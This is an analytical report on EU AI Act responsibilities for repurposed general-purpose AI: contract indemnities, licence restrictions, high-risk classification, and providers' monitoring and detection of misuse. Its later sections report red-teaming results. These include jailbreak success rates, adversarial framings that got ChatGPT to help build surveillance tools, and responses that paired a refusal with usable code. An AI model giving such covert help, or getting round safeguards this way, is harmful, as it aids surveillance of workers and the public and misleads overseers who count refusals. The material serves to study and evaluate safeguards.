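The employer has to pay the entire sum, which is more than eight years of fees, as well as the vendor's defence costs. OpenAI's agreement gives control over the defence to the party that pays an indemnity, so the employer would have to defend a model whose workings it doesn't know.

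The result changes if the applicants sue the employer. Suppose they win the same amount, and the employer believes that a fault in the assistant caused the unfair ranking. The vendor's indemnity covers only intellectual property, so the employer has to show that the vendor broke some other promise. Even if it succeeds, the limit on liability applies:

EUR 500,000 − EUR 60,000 = EUR 440,000 left with the employer

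The employer might not recover even the EUR 60,000. OpenAI, for instance, promises little beyond a service that matches its documentation in all important respects, and disclaims any promise that the service suits a particular purpose. The limit would not protect a vendor guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the employer would have to prove that.

| Situation | Employer pays | Vendor pays |
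|---|---|---|
| Applicants sue the vendor, and the employer's indemnity has no limit | EUR 500,000 | EUR 0 |
| The same, but the employer goes bankrupt and can pay only EUR 150,000 | EUR 150,000 | EUR 350,000 |
| The same as the first case, but the indemnity is limited to a year's fees | EUR 60,000 | EUR 440,000 |
| Applicants sue the employer, which proves that the vendor broke the contract | EUR 440,000 | EUR 60,000 |
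| Applicants sue the employer, which can't prove a breach | EUR 500,000 | EUR 0 |

The limit on liability applies to both companies, which makes it look even-handed, but it doesn't cover the customer's indemnity. Including that indemnity would shift EUR 440,000 from one company to the other, so the exception matters more than the amount of the limit. The limit doesn't cover the vendor's indemnity either, but that indemnity is for a different kind of claim.

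The employer might have to pay even if its recruiters had reviewed every ranking. OpenAI's customers also cover claims related to their content, and the agreement's section on customer content deals with both input, such as the CVs, and output, such as the ranking. On a broad reading, a claim about an unfair ranking relates to the customer's content however careful the customer was. An employer with any bargaining power should ask the vendor to exclude claims caused by the model itself.

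The figures hold only if the vendor was liable to the applicants, which depends on liability law and not on this contract.

### What a contract can't do

The rejected applicants never signed the contract. The employer and the vendor can't use it to take away the applicants' rights, and the applicants generally can't enforce it. If the policy requires a human to review each rejection and nobody does, the vendor can suspend the employer's access, but an applicant usually has no contractual claim. Bargaining works best when everyone who stands to lose takes part, and the applicants, who are most affected by the ranking, have no part in this contract.

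The two companies also can't contract out of their duties under the AI Act. The employer can pay the vendor to run tests and draft the technical documentation, but Punzi and colleagues note that the high-risk system's provider, here the employer, remains responsible for final compliance. Mistral AI's statement that it is never the provider of a customer's product is probably correct in most cases, but an authority would look at what each company actually did.

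A vendor may not be able to use an indemnity to recover a fine for its own breach of Article 5. The Act requires penalties to be dissuasive, and a fine hardly dissuades the vendor if the employer reimburses it. Enforceability depends on national law, and courts in some countries may refuse to enforce the indemnity on grounds of public policy, especially if the vendor acted deliberately. A vendor that relies on its customers' indemnities when it decides how many safeguards to build is therefore taking a legal risk as well as an ethical one.

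The argument that the parties know best also depends on them negotiating. Most customers accept standard terms, and they can accept OpenAI's agreement by clicking "I agree". The website State of AI cites a finding by the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability in early 2025, while only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity as standard. These figures are second-hand and should be treated as rough, but the imbalance fits the terms described here. Like OpenAI, Mistral AI limits what either side can recover to the fees of the previous twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*.

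Contracts can be changed quickly, which also favours the stronger side. Mistral AI's terms of November 2025 let a customer object to a harmful change and stay on the old terms for up to twelve months. ConductAtlas recorded that the company removed this option in September 2026. A customer that dislikes a change must now stop using the service before the change takes effect, and continued use counts as acceptance. Anthropic has also widened its conditions for high-risk uses. Its *Usage policy update* of August 2025 applied them to consumer-facing uses. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to rank job candidates. That is better for applicants, but an employer in the middle of hiring had to adapt on the provider's schedule.

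Sometimes the customer has more bargaining power than the model provider. Governments can get terms that ordinary companies can't, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026).

In 2023, the European Parliament tried to address unequal bargaining power by proposing that the AI Act include a rule against unfair terms that a supplier imposes on a small company or start-up. The final Act doesn't include the rule, so a small employer has to rely on general contract law, which in most countries protects businesses much less than consumers.

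### Use restrictions in open-weight licences

The developer of an open-weight model has no user account to suspend, so it depends on the licence. Meta's licences are typical. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates the acceptable-use policy and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep a notice that names the licence. Llama 4's users also promise not to "allow others to use" the models for forbidden purposes. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the models. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* repeat this indemnity for customers who get a Llama model through Microsoft's cloud.

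This works reasonably well as long as each recipient agrees to the terms. But suppose a hobbyist downloads a model under such a licence, fine-tunes it to score faces for signs of stress, and uploads the result without the licence or the policy. An employer finds the file and uses it on its staff. Chae and colleagues identify several obstacles to the developer suing the employer for breaking the policy.

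The employer never agreed to any terms, and a contract normally needs consent. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without bringing them to the user's attention. The employer may not even have had notice of the policy, because the hobbyist left it out. Often the original developer gives no notice either. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026, and found an acceptable-use policy for only 106, or 21.2%.

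The developer could try copyright law, which binds people who never signed a contract. If copyright protects the weights, the employer needs a licence to copy them and must accept its conditions. But copyright protects human authorship, and a training process produced the weights. Chae and colleagues consider protection unlikely, although no court has settled the question. Their analysis rests mainly on American cases, so a European court might decide differently. If the weights are not protected, the employer doesn't need a licence, and the developer has only a contract to which the employer is not a party.

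Some developers undermine their own restrictions. About 61% of the models in the sample use permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which give everyone broad rights to use, change and share the material. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids restrictions on fields of use. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate list of forbidden uses, the licence already permits those uses. Alibaba does this with many of its Qwen models. Its usage policy doesn't appear in the model cards or the licences, so a user could read everything that comes with the model and never learn about the policy.

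Even with a perfect licence, the developer would probably not know there was anyone to sue, because the employer runs the model on its own computers.

To address the legal objections, Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models that include the use restrictions from the start, and standard templates for the policies. About 18% of the models in their sample already have a custom licence of this kind. Such licences remove the conflict with open-source terms, and standard wording would help later users recognise what they have agreed to. Licences spread through reuse. According to Klyman, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 licence by 2024.

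Defenders can also reply that a restriction is useful even if nobody sues. A software company that sells to banks has to explain which licences its product depends on, and its customers' lawyers will notice a forbidden use. Repositories can take down copies that lack the required terms. These pressures influence companies with a reputation and assets to protect, probably including most employers that would build a recruiting tool on an open model. They do little to restrain the hobbyist in the example, or an employer that finds the file and uses it without checking the terms.

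Mistral AI's usage policy, by contrast, does not apply to its open-source models or to products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. An employer that downloads one of the open-source models is bound by the law and the model's licence, but not by Mistral AI's list of forbidden uses.

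## Whether a written exclusion keeps a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category

Article 25(1)(c) makes the employer the provider only if the assistant did not already count as high-risk. If it did when the vendor sold it, the vendor had a provider's full duties from the start, and the employer is an ordinary deployer.

While negotiating the Act, the EU considered a rule that would have let a vendor keep its general-purpose system out of the high-risk category by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

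### The exemption the Council wanted in 2022

In December 2022 the Council adopted a negotiating position with separate rules for general-purpose AI systems. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission was to adapt in later legislation. Article 4c would have exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system.

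The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures against it. A strict reading of these conditions could have nearly eliminated the exemption, because the maker of a capable chat assistant nearly always has reason to expect that somebody will use it to rank job applicants.

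Parliament and the Council dropped these rules in the final negotiations and adopted duties for general-purpose models instead. The Act therefore contains no express rule that a general-purpose system is high-risk if customers could put it to a high-risk use, or that a written exclusion keeps it out of that category. The closest remaining rule is the exception to a vendor's duty to help a new provider. It applies only after the assistant has changed category, so it doesn't settle which category the assistant was in when the vendor sold it.

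### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, contains two rules on this question. Under the first, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission then treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

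Under the second rule, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning provide for or promote high-risk uses. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. A reference to "the uses listed in Annex III" may not be concrete enough, since a recruiter would have to look up the list to find out that it includes ranking applicants.

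Lawyers have put the second rule more strongly than the Commission did. The law firm Freshfields omits the condition about promotion and says that an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* warns that contractual carve-outs need "coherent operational substance". If that means technical blocks, it goes beyond paragraph 12, which is about how a provider describes and presents its system. A regulator could still argue that a provider doesn't "consistently limit" a use that its product performs on request.

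Requiring human review is not an exclusion. In the chapter on Annex III, the European Commission states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within the listed uses, and that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring it. A review condition like Anthropic's describes how customers may carry out a high-risk use, so it looks more like permission than exclusion. Unless the provider's other materials rule the use out, the draft would probably make such an assistant high-risk from the start.

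The Act's exemptions for minor tasks wouldn't help the provider either. The Commission thinks they don't cover scoring, ranking or a specific recommendation about a case. They also don't apply to profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Ranking applicants on their CVs almost certainly fits that definition.

The Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change. Even the final version won't be binding, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use it as their starting point, and a company that classifies its system differently will need written reasons.

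### Three vendors and one employer

Suppose three vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each launch a chat assistant in 2028, after the high-risk duties for recruitment have begun to apply. The assistants are equally good at ranking CVs. An employer buys one, and its recruiters routinely use it to rank applicants.

**Alder** advertises "one assistant for all your company's work" and doesn't mention high-risk uses. Under paragraph 12, its assistant was high-risk from the first sale, because hiring is part of a company's work and anyone could foresee the use. Alder is the provider and the employer is a deployer. There is no new provider, so Alder has no duty to help one. Instead, it should have assessed the assistant for recruitment and given the employer instructions for using it there. It should have done the same for marking exams, assessing loan applicants and every other Annex III use that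 its advertising covers and its assistant can perform.

**Birch** forbids the use of its system for recruitment in its terms, but its website shows a recruiter pasting in forty CVs and getting back the best five. The clause doesn't keep the system out of the high-risk category, so Birch is the provider and owes the same duties as Alder. An employer who does what the website showed has broken its contract with Birch. Birch might be able to suspend the employer's account for that, but it would still be the provider.

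Cedar excludes ranking job applicants and the other Annex III uses in its terms, instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so its assistant is not high-risk when sold. The employer becomes the provider by making the ranking a regular part of hiring, and Cedar doesn't have to help the employer.

The table compares these results with those under a stricter reading of the Act, where a use counts only if the vendor has specifically described or promoted it.

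| Vendor | Under the Commission's draft | If only specifically described or promoted uses count |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, silent on high-risk uses | Alder is the provider and owes the full duties | The employer becomes the provider, and Alder must help |
| Birch, which forbids recruitment but advertises it | Birch is the provider and owes the full duties | The same, because sales material is part of the Act's definition |
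| Cedar, which excludes high-risk uses everywhere | The employer becomes the provider, and Cedar owes no help | The same |

Only Alder's position depends on which reading is right. Birch would have a weak case even if the Commission had never written any guidelines.

Cedar's exclusion has to cover every high-risk use, though. If it excludes recruitment but not exam marking, the assistant might already be high-risk because of its use in education, and Article 25(1)(c) would then not apply. The employer could still become the provider through a substantial modification under point (b), but that test depends on an initial conformity assessment, which Cedar never carried out. The Commission's draft doesn't address this case.

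If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, Alder can put itself in Cedar's position by editing its documents, without changing the assistant. That would cost much less than assessing the assistant for exams, loans and hiring, so most vendors like Alder would probably do it. Clear warnings might lead some employers to buy a proper recruitment tool instead. Employers that ignored the warnings would be in the same position as Cedar's customer, and a system that nobody had tested for hiring would rank their applicants.

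### The argument over the definition

Alder's lawyers would start with the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12), which includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A slogan about all of a company's work doesn't specify a context or conditions. And if every foreseeable use were part of the intended purpose, the Act's separate term for foreseeable misuse would cover little.

The European Commission accepts much of this elsewhere in the same draft. Paragraph 10 defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 77, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless the purpose defined by its provider includes a listed use. It is therefore unclear how foreseeability can help make Alder's assistant high-risk.

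The Council's 2022 text covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and the legislature removed that rule. Alder can also argue, then, that the Commission is now bringing it back through guidelines. But the legislature removed the exemption for written exclusions too, so the history doesn't show that such a clause has any special force.

The Commission's best answer is that the definition also includes advertisements. If Alder promises help with all of a company's work, it can hardly call hiring an unintended use. Feasibility and foreseeability then help determine what a broad promise covers. They can also narrow its scope, because a vendor that offers help with "anything" doesn't intend its chat assistant to run a city's water supply. On this reading, paragraphs 12 and 77 are consistent, since both start from what the provider said.

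Article 75(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission some support. It set out what national authorities had to do when they suspected that a general-purpose system didn't comply with the Act, if deployers could use that system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. The legislature therefore seems to have expected some of these systems to be subject to duties of their own, although the provision didn't specify that these were the high-risk duties.

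The Commission's reading is defensible as long as authorities use foreseeability only to interpret the vendor's own claims, not as sufficient grounds for calling a system high-risk. The vendor in the running example offers its assistant only for drafting, searching and summarising. If its materials are that narrow, the better view is that the assistant was not high-risk when sold, even if the employer's use of it for ranking was foreseeable. The employer then becomes the provider, and the vendor has to help unless it clearly excluded the use. A single advertisement promising help with "every task in your business" could reverse that result.

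### Responses from industry and civil society

When the consultation on the draft guidelines closed, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that business groups complained the draft left legal uncertainties and could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk category.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, criticized paragraph 12 most directly. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), it says that paragraph and two others "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants acceptable-use policies and contract terms to count when systems are classified, and it asks for examples of limits that are consistent enough. It would also treat any high-risk use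 of a general-purpose system by a downstream company as a change of purpose under Article 25(1)(c), because the original provider may be unable to see or control that use.

"Eliminate" is an exaggeration, since Cedar's assistant would remain a general-purpose system outside the high-risk category. The request for examples is reasonable, because a vendor has to classify its system before selling it and risks a fine for getting this wrong. But BSA would also treat a system as not high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost any vendor could write that about a chat assistant while leaving customers free to rank applicants with it. This would make high-risk classification even easier to avoid than under the Council's 2022 text, which required an explicit exclusion made in good faith.

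Small developers often build single-purpose products on someone else's general-purpose model. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) asks the Commission to classify such products by their stated purpose, not by what the model could theoretically do. A tool that sorts invoices should not become high-risk because the model inside it could also compare CVs. Paragraph 12 already seems to allow for this, since it concerns systems that providers present as broadly applicable, so the Commission could easily confirm the point.

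The two trade groups disagree about when customers should become responsible. BSA wants the downstream company to be responsible for every high-risk use of a general-purpose system, while ACT wants assurance that ordinary configuration, fine-tuning or use in a particular setting won't unexpectedly turn a company into a provider. Each position suits the group's own members, because large vendors would pass duties to their customers and the small companies that buy from them would avoid taking on duties unexpectedly.

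The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation focused on digital rights, warned against reading Annex III either too broadly or too narrowly, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. It pointed out that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider never intended this. Like ACT, it asked the Commission to clarify when a deployer takes on a provider's duties.

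The organisation also objected that some examples in the draft wrongly suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. It wants more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output even when the decision is formally theirs.

### What a court would have to decide

A case could reach the Court of Justice if an authority fined a vendor like Alder and a national court asked the Court how to interpret Article 3(12). The high-risk duties for recruitment don't apply until December 2027, so a ruling is probably years away.

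The Court would first have to decide whether a broad sales claim "specifies" the uses it covers. It ruled on a related question about medical devices in 2012, in *Brain Products v BioSemi*. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, and a competitor argued that it needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that the law did not require certification for a product that its manufacturer had not conceived for medical purposes. That ruling supports giving weight to the manufacturer's intention, which helps Cedar. It helps Alder less, because Alder offered its assistant for everything. The AI Act's definition may still lead the Court to a different result.

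It is harder to say whether the vendor's conduct after the sale can undo a careful exclusion. If Cedar's support staff show customers how to write a good ranking request, that could count as a statement about the assistant's purpose. But if Cedar only learns that hundreds of customers rank applicants with its assistant, and keeps renewing their contracts, the exclusion might remain valid under the present wording, even if Cedar never enforced it. Paragraph 78 of the draft requires a provider to assess the intended use before it releases the system, and paragraph 12 doesn't mention enforcement. The Council's 2022 text would have required Cedar to act on what it knew.

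## Whether providers can detect and stop repurposing

Cedar excluded recruitment in all its documents, but its customers may still be using its assistant to rank applicants. The European Commission expects a provider to act once it learns of a banned use, but Cedar can't act on uses it doesn't know about. How much it can find out depends on how customers access the model and what they do with it.

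### What the provider sees in each channel

| Channel | What the provider can see | What it can block | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Requests, files, answers and the account's history | Any request or answer | Review the account, restrict it or close it |
| Its API | Requests and answers, but not the customer's product | Any request or answer | Review stored logs and withdraw access |
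| Resale through a cloud company | Sometimes very little, because the reseller may hold the stored traffic | What the model refuses and what the reseller filters | Rely on the reseller to investigate and act |
| Accounts without data retention | Each request as it passes through | Any request or answer | Act on alerts, without the content behind them |
| Downloaded weights | Only public traces, such as shared copies | Nothing | Enforce the licence and change the next version |

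A provider can best see how its model is used when people use it through an app. If an employer uploads a batch of CVs every Monday, the account's history shows the pattern. But people can use some chat assistants, including ChatGPT, without logging in, and then the provider has no history to review and no account to close.

With an API, the provider sees the requests but not the product that sends them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and the results of its automated checks. A recruiting tool with a fixed prompt should be fairly easy to find in such logs, because the same instruction to rank applicants appears thousands of times.

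A different design hides the ranking from the provider. The recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues described turns CVs and job descriptions into vectors and measures how close they are. A company could get the vectors from the provider's API and compare them on its own computers. The provider would then receive a stream of CVs to convert into vectors, as it would from a job board improving its search function.

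Cutting off an API customer can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If one employer misuses a software company's product and the model provider withdraws the software company's access, every other customer of that product loses the service too.

When a cloud company resells a model, it holds the evidence of misuse, but the model's maker wrote the acceptable-use policy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifier flags. It doesn't share this data with the models' makers. However, AWS documentation from June 2026 made sharing data with the model's maker a condition of using Fable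 5, so the rule on sharing may have changed or may vary by region.

When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask about the use, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't reply. It has to apply rules written by the model makers. AWS warns public-sector customers that the limits on surveillance, biometric identification and profiling differ between models, and that some model makers grant exceptions. A flagged request for facial recognition could therefore be a breach or an approved use, and its text may look the same either way.

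### Accounts whose data the provider does not keep

Some business customers have agreements that require the provider to delete their content as soon as it has answered. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and refuse it, but it can't search past requests for a pattern. OpenAI's existing checks for these accounts judge each interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

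Rankings can be hard to detect because no single request has to contain one. A recruiter might ask the assistant to score forty CVs out of ten, each in a separate request, and then rank them by sorting the scores in a spreadsheet. The recruiter may not be trying to hide anything, since many people would do the job this way.

Data protection can widen the gap. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its API content in Europe must use one of four special settings. Two of them, Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring, keep customer content out of the abuse logs, with a few exceptions for images and files. European companies that are careful about where their data goes may therefore be among the customers whose use OpenAI can review least. OpenAI makes customers with these two settings responsible for making sure their users follow its policies, but this doesn't help much if the customer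 is doing the repurposing.

The zero-retention terms exclude the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. So OpenAI may be able to catch a manager who uploads team calls to a personal account more easily than one who uses the company's own system.

### Tools for finding misuse

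A provider can start by checking who its customers are. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss applying banking's familiar "know your customer" checks to cloud companies, and note that critics consider them incompatible with privacy rules. Such a check might expose a false identity, but it reveals little about a real employer that buys an assistant to draft letters and starts ranking applicants with it a year later. It could help more with emotion recognition, because a hospital can claim the medical exception much more plausibly than a call centre can.

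After sign-up, providers rely mainly on classifiers to detect and stop repurposing. These are programs, often AI models themselves, that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists several places to put such checks, including the prompt, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the final output.

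The best-known performance figures measure attempts to defeat safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers it had trained mainly to block help with chemical weapons. They cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues found that, across the industry, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

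These figures are almost no help in judging whether a provider would catch the recruiter with forty CVs, who isn't attacking the safeguards. Even a classifier that is very hard to evade can let the ranking through, because nobody trained it to detect rankings.

Providers analyse many requests together to find misuse that a single request doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 to find such misuse. The rule now covers six of its models on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although eligible customers can temporarily use the generally available ones without retention.

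Both companies have designed systems that look for patterns without letting their staff read the content. Anthropic's system can keep the data in the customer's cloud storage, where automated checks analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also lets customers investigate alerts, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate.

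Whether a flag helps stop repurposing depends on who receives it. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password, the bank is the right company to warn. But if an employer's own managers decided to analyse their team's faces, a flag sent only to the employer goes to the company that is breaking the law. A large company's compliance department might still stop the managers, but a small company may not have one. The signals that Anthropic names are also far from hiring, since they concern cyberattacks, biological threats and compromised login details.

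Providers can also study usage without looking for individual offenders. Anthropic's Clio tool summarises conversations, groups similar ones and can show staff the groups without revealing whose conversations they contain. A vendor could use a similar tool to learn that thousands of conversations involve ranking job applicants. It could then add a warning to the product or correct its sales material without knowing which employers were involved.

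The last step is usually for a person to review the account and ask the customer for an explanation. Microsoft normally gives customers of its Azure OpenAI service a chance to explain or fix a problem before suspending them, except in severe or repeated cases. This review is slow, but the customer can supply facts that no classifier could find in the text.

### Why a sexual image is easier to catch than a ranking

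A provider can check a generated picture for nudity before releasing it, however the user worded the request. But the provider may not know whether the picture shows a real person or whether that person consented. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing guidance doesn't specify how closely a picture must resemble someone for the person to count as identifiable. Measuring facial similarity doesn't settle this, because in one experiment the paper cites, the software reported matches that human reviewers disputed. A provider can avoid both questions by blocking all realistic nudity, but this would also block some pictures that artists and doctors need.

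Providers make an exception to their promises of confidentiality for images of child sexual abuse, where consent is irrelevant. OpenAI scans uploaded images for such material even on zero-retention accounts, and keeps suspected images for manual review. AWS may block a request containing such material and report it to the authorities. Providers can evidently inspect confidential traffic when they and the law consider the harm serious enough.

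Ranking applicants leaves visible traces too. A classifier could probably learn to recognise a pile of CVs and a request for the best five. It would have more trouble distinguishing recruitment from a conference organiser comparing speakers or a teacher preparing an exercise for human resources students. The bigger difficulty is that ranking applicants is legal if the companies involved meet the high-risk requirements, and the prompt doesn't show whether a conformity assessment was done. Even a detector that recognised every ranking couldn't distinguish a compliant employer from a non-compliant one.

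A provider may not be able to tell whether a use of emotion recognition is banned, because that depends on the setting and the purpose. Suppose someone uploads a video of six people and asks who looks unhappy. The same video and question could come from the manager of those six people, a market researcher with paid volunteers or a film editor choosing a take.

| Use | What the content shows | What the provider may not know |
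|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of an adult | Nudity or sexual activity | Whether the person is real and has consented |
| Ranking job applicants | CVs and a request to compare them | Whether this is real hiring, and whether anyone has met the high-risk requirements |
| Inferring emotions from a video | Faces and a question about feelings | Whether the people are employees or students, and whether an exception applies |

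A detector can miss many violations when the important facts are outside the text it reads. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) used 120 cases in which an AI agent could break a company's rules without any sign of it in the visible content. Whether an action was allowed might depend, for instance, on a document's intended audience. A checker that read only the visible content was right in 96.06% of the cases it flagged, but it found only 40.13% of the violations. The experiment concerned companies' internal rules, and its designers hid the relevant facts on purpose, so the figures don't carry over to the AI Act. But a vendor has the same problem when it can see a video call but not the employment contracts of the people on it.

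Before analysing faces or voices, a vendor's assistant could get the missing fact by asking who the people are and why the user wants to know. It could also explain the ban at that point. Dishonest managers would lie, but managers who had never heard of the ban might stop, and they probably far outnumber the dishonest ones.

### How most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the use it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are repurposing its model. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

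1,000 × 90% = 900 correct flags

999,000 × 1% = 9,990 false alarms

900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = about 8% of flags are right

The detector also misses 100 of the 1,000 offenders. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would suspend about eleven innocent customers for each guilty one.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are repurposing the model, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI models, uses an equivalent formula. The result depends heavily on *p*, as the same detector shows at different levels of repurposing:

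| Accounts repurposing, out of 1,000,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half of the examples are harmful. A company could truthfully advertise that 99% of its detector's flags were right in testing, while customers using it found that 92% of the flags they received were wrong. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns about this and therefore calculates results for settings where 1%, 5% or 10% of the material is harmful.

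The table also suggests that different uses need different responses. If only one account in a thousand analyses employees' faces, most flags will be false, so somebody has to check them. Ranking applicants may be much more common. Most flags would then be right, but the provider would have 99,000 of them. That is too many to investigate one by one, so an automatic warning would make more sense.

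A second check helps if it brings in new information. Suppose a reviewer looks at the whole account, asks the customer about the use, and then confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false alarms. The provider is left with 810 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct, but it now misses 190 offenders instead of 100.

| Checks | Correct flags | False alarms | Share right | Offenders missed |
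|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Detector, then a check with new information | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 190 |
| Detector, then a check that clears only half of the false alarms | 810 | 4,995 | 14% | 190 |

The bottom row shows what might happen if the second check were another program reading the same text, since text that confused the first program would often confuse the second. Human reviewers don't always agree with each other. In *PreAct-Bench*, people rated how unethical an AI system's actions were on a scale from 0 to 5, and their average agreement score was 0.469, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

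At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 10,890 flags would take 1,815 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, which a provider could afford. The more serious problem is that the reviewer would read the files of 9,990 customers who had done nothing wrong.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per account. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent requests, and an innocent customer sends 1,000 requests a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A provider that investigated every flagged account would investigate most of its busy customers.

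### ChatGPT and requests for surveillance help

A provider can avoid some of these problems by having the model refuse a harmful request immediately. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) reports how often ChatGPT refused requests for help with surveillance. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and inferring private facts about people. Half of the requests stated the task plainly, and the rest used various framings meant to get round the model's safeguards.

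ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones, or about two-thirds overall. Hussain then repeated the 22 plain requests that had failed, this time with a standard piece of adversarial text in front, and eight succeeded. Some requests were close to the uses in this report's example. ChatGPT helped with plain requests for a system to read job applicants' emotions and for a product to profile employees covertly.

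The results differed widely by category. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. Hussain's explanation is that many surveillance requests read like ordinary technical tasks. The engineering for a camera system is much the same whether it protects a warehouse or tracks protesters.

A few responses contained a refusal followed by usable code. Two standard classifiers from earlier research scored these responses as harmless overall. A provider that measures safety by counting refusals could therefore overlook some of the help its model gives.

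The figures describe these 110 requests and can't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests partly by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, and kept the adversarial approaches that had worked in a pilot. The plain and adversarial requests also described different tasks, so the gap between 33 and 40 doesn't measure the effect of the adversarial wording. One person judged all the answers. Two AI models checked those judgments and agreed with them 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions, but one of the models had also helped write the requests.

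Hussain ran the tests between March and May 2026, and ChatGPT's public site didn't show which version of the model was answering. OpenAI has released newer models since then. Hussain also counted an answer as help without grading how dangerous it was, and some of the requests could have had lawful purposes.

Hussain could see only ChatGPT's answers, which is the main limit of this evidence on detection. OpenAI may have flagged some of the conversations afterwards, and it has banned accounts for surveillance work before. But Hussain used ChatGPT without logging in and started a new session for each request, as anyone else can, so OpenAI had no account to ban and little history to connect the requests.

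### Open-weight models after the download

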